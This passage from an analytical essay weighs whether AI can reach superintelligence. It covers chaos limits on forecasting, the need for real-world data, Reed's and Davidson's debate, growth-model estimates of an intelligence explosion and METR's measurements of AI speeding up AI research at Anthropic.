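Amodei thinks intelligence can eventually get around some of these limits, perhaps through a new laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals. He expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Part of his argument is that people sometimes fail to see what they could do with data they already have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

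The limit from chaos is easy to calculate. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If τ is the time in which an error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), then an initial error ε reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after roughly

T = τ · ln(Δ/ε)

Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely extends a prediction by about seven of these characteristic times (ln 1000 ≈ 6.9). Suppose errors in a weather forecast grow by a factor of e every two days. Instruments 1,000 times more precise would extend the forecast by about 14 days, and extending it by 28 days would require instruments a million times more precise. The gain would be smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster.

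A superintelligence with today's instruments would get none of these extra days, because reasoning can't supply digits that nobody has measured. It could still make better use of the existing data. In 2023, without better instruments, DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional weather forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures tested.

Chaos also limits forecasting more than it limits action. A driver can't predict the car's exact path for the next ten minutes, but doesn't need to, because they can keep looking and correcting. Physicists showed in 1990 that small, well-timed nudges can even keep a chaotic system on a chosen path. But this requires repeated observation, so an agent can't do all of its thinking in advance.

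### A world bigger than the learner

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis extends this need for observation to most of what an agent does. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their claim that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". More computing power doesn't necessarily close the gap, because the environment contains other agents whose computing power also grows.

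Sutton and Javed apply this to artificial training data in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the interview in which they described Oak Lab's plans. Sutton says any simulator is tiny compared with the world and leaves out details such as the wear in a particular robot's motors and what the person across the table is thinking. Javed gives the example of a drone that finds its way by echoes, as a bat does. He thinks choosing the data to teach it this skill takes an expert who has largely solved the problem already, while a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need one.

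*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves a theorem about a decision maker with a limited number of memory states in a world with N possible states. If memory grows faster than N, the decision maker's results approach those of an ideal reasoner. If memory grows only as fast as N or more slowly, a gap remains, and under a further assumption about how probability is spread over the states, results eventually get worse. For example, if memory doubles from 1,000 states to 2,000 while the world grows from 100 to 400, the decision maker has only five memory states for each state of the world instead of ten.

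*The World Is Bigger!* describes a setting in which an agent faces limits whatever its capacity, because the agent is part of the world it has to predict. A computer simulating the whole world in full detail would also have to simulate itself.

This also applies to people, who have even less memory. The big world hypothesis therefore rules out a system that learns everything important beforehand and then stops learning, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence. The details a small agent has to ignore may also seldom matter. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the hypothesis with the view of Huh and colleagues that models trained on enough data converge on the reality behind the data. If simulators did the same, an agent could learn in one and then act in the real world without further learning. But Huh and colleagues measured only partial convergence, which is weak support for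 relying on this.

### Reed's argument and Forethought's reply

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies similar concerns to the plans of AI companies. He argues that automating AI research won't quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields:

1. A system gets good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks, and in most cases the data don't exist.
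3. Nobody can produce these data by simulation.
4. They will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed supports the first premise by pointing to how companies now improve their models. Mechanize, which builds practice environments, describes an engineer spending about a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. If models could easily transfer skills from one task to another, such work would hardly be worth paying for. Models have proved long-open conjectures, which shows that they can go well beyond the problems they practised on, but they had practised mathematics a great deal.

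To support the second premise, Reed asks how well AI would program if the internet had never existed. He thinks AI is in that position for most jobs. A program is text, so a model that learns to predict code learns to do the task. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says a more efficient learner wouldn't help, because even the best learner can't learn anything from zero data.

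Reed doubts simulation for two reasons. First, a system cut off from the real task can't measure whether it is improving. On SWE-bench, a programming test, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. Customers reveal what they want partly by what they buy, and nobody knows how an enemy will respond to a new drone until somebody flies it. Reed spends weeks planning his strategy for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about 12 hours, and finds his plans useless after five minutes of play.

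Davidson's article for Forethought, published four months later, answers an unnamed sceptic who raises much the same objection. Davidson agrees that trained networks transfer badly to new tasks, but argues that the algorithms that train them transfer well. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for sound, images and controlling agents. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, and it also works for string theory. An AI company could therefore develop a learning algorithm on programming and mathematics, then test whether it can also learn World of Warcraft, accounting software and awkward government computer systems. If it can, Davidson expects the algorithm to work for ordinary jobs too.

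The new learner would still need data about those jobs. Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience. Some companies would refuse because their data keeps them ahead of competitors, but he thinks many would accept a deal in which the resulting AI worked only for them. He guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion in AI research.

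Both men therefore think AI will need data from real work. Reed's point about zero data doesn't count against Davidson's plan, which includes collecting some. They disagree about whether researchers in a data centre could recognise a good learning algorithm, and about how long collecting the data would take.

Reed says that developing the algorithm requires a varied set of real problems, which evolution had. This weakens Davidson's savanna example, since evolution tested brains against the real world for hundreds of millions of years. The transformer is a better example, because its inventors tested it mainly on translation and it later worked for images too. But AI may have difficulty finding such an algorithm, because the agents in Owen and Bye's experiment fell far short of a recent training technique developed by humans.

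Davidson's 300 years of data would consist of thousands of short stretches recorded at the same time. If 1,000 cancer doctors wore cameras for four months, the recordings couldn't show whether patients who began treatment during that time would be alive five years later. Old medical records would help, but only with treatments that doctors have already tried. A system that copies experts can become about as good as they are, but to become much better, it has to try something new and wait for the result.

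Running many copies of an AI speeds up practice but doesn't shorten this kind of waiting. Genewein and colleagues note that copies can share what they learn, so a million of them could together gain over 100 years of practice in an hour. That would be very useful in bookkeeping, where mistakes are often found within days. Davidson's timetable is most plausible for such work, and Reed's doubts are strongest where results take years or depend on how other people respond.

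Amodei's position is between theirs. Reed counts him among those who think progress in AI research would make other abilities almost trivial to acquire. But Amodei expects biology to speed up only about tenfold, because experiments take time.

### Hypotheses waiting for a test

If AI makes hypotheses easier to come up with but no easier to test, scientists will have more ideas than they can try, and testing will limit progress. Amodei's particle physicists are already in this position, and more theories would help them little.

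Better judgement could make up for a shortage of experiments. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and one in 20 is right, so it makes one discovery every two months. If better reasoning raised the share to one in four, the same number of tests would produce five discoveries in that time. But even if every hypothesis were right, the laboratory could confirm only ten a month, 20 times as many as at the start. To confirm more, it would need faster or cheaper tests, and an AI that was good at designing them might help more than one that proposed better hypotheses.

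## Whether AI that automates AI research would reach superintelligence

Many AI experiments are quick to run because they are programs. If AI systems did the research, each better system could help build the next one. This loop would speed up if AI got better at research faster than improvements got harder to find, and fade if it didn't.

### A loop that can speed up or slow down

The usual model follows a single number, A, the quality of AI software. A rises when the same computers can do more useful AI work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the model to a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. It can be written as

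dA/dt = c · R^p · A^(1−q)

R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent p shows how much extra researchers help. At p = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while at a lower p they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent q shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. At q = 0, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. At a higher q, the percentage falls as A rises.

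With human researchers, R depends on hiring. If AI does all the research, a company that doubles A can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so R grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(p−q), which rises over time only if r = p/q exceeds 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(q−p) times as long as the one before.

If q = 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the times are:

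| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Third doubling | 15.8 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

Software becomes about 1,000 times better in every column, so a low r doesn't prevent large improvements. But at r = 1.2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Researchers use the equation to describe part of the growth, and assume that some limit it leaves out will take effect before growth becomes infinite.

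### Estimates of r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to argue that governments should prepare for such an explosion. The paper came out of a University of Cambridge programme in September. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Tom Davidson. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

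If past progress was steady, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software quality doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, r was 1.5. Chan and colleagues take their figures from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. The central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

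Averaging the central estimates gives p = 1.40 and q = 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, and calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. But with the same numbers, A becomes infinite after 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up comes only about two months before the model must fail.

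The value of p, 1.40, is also suspicious. Jones assumed that p is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. With p at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster. The data determine the ratio r better than they determine p or q separately, so r may be about right even if p is wrong. If p were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

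The historical data have further weaknesses. They measure how much compute it takes to train a model of a given ability, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how much compute it takes to run a trained model. They also mostly leave out progress after pretraining, which would make the true r higher. Better AI researchers could also matter more than the model allows, because one brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones can't.

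### Limited computing power

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers, if expert-level AI took about as much computing power to run as today's models. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate comes from dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the number a model uses to do a day's worth of research.

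Those millions would have to share the computers available for experiments, and new chips and data centres take years to build. An analysis by Whitfill and Wu (2025), which the paper cites, implies that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't remove this limit, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor.

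Small experiments could get around the problem if their results held at larger scale, as scaling laws for the loss often do. But some advances, such as the transformer, bring large gains only in large training runs. A company that couldn't increase its training computation might never find the next advance of this kind, or might gain little from it.

Davidson, in his article for Forethought, suggests that software progress might have been half as fast if training computation had stayed constant. Half of the measured software growth would then have come from bigger training runs, which would halve r, the growth of software divided by the growth of research effort. The highest of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates would fall from 1.9 to 0.95. Davidson accepts that this could very plausibly prevent an explosion. It seems the most serious objection to the estimates, because a plausible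 correction takes all three below 1.

### Running out of human examples

Davidson also considers ways a lack of data could stop the loop. One is what he calls the human-quality ceiling. Developers have improved training data by filtering out poor text and paying experts to demonstrate their work. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. These methods rely on skill that people already have, so they stop working once AI is better than the best people.

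After that, AI has to make better examples itself. It could think for a long time about a problem and train its successor to reach the same answer quickly, or set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Davidson expects both methods to work but to take more resources. This also matters for the estimates of r, because much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. But developers already work close to the ceiling in many areas, and if progress hasn't slowed there, the effect is probably small.

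Davidson calls another problem the paradigm tax. Models understand the transformer well partly because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that explain or use it. If an AI invented a replacement, its successors would have no such material to learn from. An AI could write a paper about the invention, but today's models need far more than one paper to master an idea. So a system that matched human researchers on existing techniques might fall behind them on the techniques it invented.

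The AI could generate thousands of worked examples of the new technique, or find a learning method that needs fewer. Either would take time and computing power. A company could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then it would miss some of the best ones. Davidson thinks the ceiling and the tax together would probably at most double the length of the explosion.

### Why a constant handicap doesn't stop acceleration

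Suppose these problems make every step take 50 per cent longer. In the example with r = 1.2, the first three doublings would take 18, 15.7 and 13.6 months instead of 12, 10.4 and 9.1. Each would still be shorter than the last, because this kind of slowdown lowers c in the equation, while the ratio between successive doubling times depends only on p and q.

Davidson's argument therefore holds if the handicap is constant. If each new technique were harder to teach than the one before, the handicap would grow. At r = 1.2, growth of about 15 per cent with every doubling would cancel the acceleration. Davidson argues that the move from one superhuman system to the next is harder by roughly the same amount each time, but nobody has data on this.

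A fixed delay has a different effect. If every doubling took an extra three months, perhaps for safety tests, the doubling time would still fall, but it would level off just above three months.

Training runs also take time, and some now last three months or more. By the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software has to double in about 16 days. To keep that pace, developers would have to improve models without retraining them, shorten the runs, or gain several doublings from each run.

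Ord considers the case where a trip round the loop can't get any shorter. If each trip takes three months and successive trips multiply A by 2, 4, 8 and 16, A rises about a thousandfold in a year. This is faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite at every date. Ord proves that A can become infinite in a finite time only if the trips get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. A minimum training time therefore prevents A from becoming infinite in the standard model, but still allows an extremely fast explosion.

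### Measurements from Anthropic

The clearest public figures on how much research AI already does come from Anthropic. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

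These figures measure AI's share of the work rather than the speed of research. If writing code had taken 40 per cent of a researcher's time and now took none, the researcher would get through about 1.7 times as much work. AI may also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Chan and colleagues think automation can't yet sustain an explosion, though they believe newer systems are getting close.

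METR tried to measure the speed directly by studying Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. It relied mainly on an index that combines results from many AI tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

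In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project analysis, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80 per cent of a 90 per cent gain gives about the same figure. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent.

They therefore brought forward their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They used several methods, including these:

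| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use the project's full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods aren't independent, because they rely largely on figures from one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They also couldn't confidently explain why their earlier model had been wrong.

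Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress would be a bigger change than it sounds:

1. Bigger training runs contribute part of the progress, and AI researchers haven't sped those up. So software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
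3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by now may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with this. But the assumption in the second step also makes an intelligence explosion harder to achieve. If labour and experiments matter equally and computing power is fixed, p is only 0.5. In the standard model, r then exceeds 1 only if q is below 0.5.

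The standard model may be too pessimistic, though, in assuming that research labour grows in proportion to A. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's results show that a moderate improvement in models has recently produced a large increase in research labour. If that continued, the loop could accelerate even with a low p.

Davidson therefore now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate. The speed-up so far counts against the view that a shortage of experiments would block faster progress from the start. It doesn't show what will happen when labour has grown another hundredfold without a matching increase in computing power.

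### Other explanations for the speed-up

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that many AI researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. One can also accept Anthropic's figures but doubt that AI caused the improvement they show. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar jump in their rate of improvement in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. AI agents were then too weak to have done much of the research.

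Anthropic's models had no such jump in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later. Each company has sped up once, whereas one might expect the industry as a whole to have sped up twice if AI had added a second doubling on top of the first.

METR's results give this reading some support. Its estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies, and it thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. But METR also judged that AI was the main reason progress was still fast a year later. Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of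 this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Using 1.4 instead of 1.9 makes a large difference. If AI produced 80 per cent of the gain at 1.4, it was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3. By the first two steps of Cotra's argument, a speedup of that size would take only two to three times as much labour. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true overall figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

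The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning works best. Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast on such tasks, they may be improving more slowly at choosing worthwhile research questions, which automating AI research also requires.

nostalgebraist's explanation seems at least as good as METR's for the jump in late 2025. It is weaker for late 2026, when AI was doing far more of the research. A single change in training method should raise the rate of progress once, whereas a strengthening loop should keep raising it. One year of scores from one company is too little to distinguish the two.

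### From AI research to every other field

A value of r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but not that it reaches any particular level. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computers and physics set limits. If that happened after six doublings, software would be 64 times better when the acceleration ended, compared with about a million times better after 20 doublings. Estimates from past data don't show how many doublings are available.

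The meaning of "a million times better" is also unclear. Ord points out that in the usual version of the model, A measures efficiency, so the number of AI researchers grows without limit while each stays about as good as before. He therefore calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer. Whether more labour alone would amount to superintelligence depends on whether the definition counts millions of copies working together.

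A superhuman AI researcher might be poor at other work. Lifland and colleagues therefore separately forecast when AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They put the chance of this arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, so they expect a short gap between the two kinds of AI.

The length of the gap depends largely on how quickly AI could learn other jobs, which Davidson and Reed disagree about. AI research is unusually easy for AI to learn inside an AI company, because the company has records of its own work and can test a change by running it. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general.

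The growth model can't settle this, because A is a single number. A thousandfold rise in A could mean a thousand times more AI researchers and no new knowledge of how to treat a patient or run a factory.
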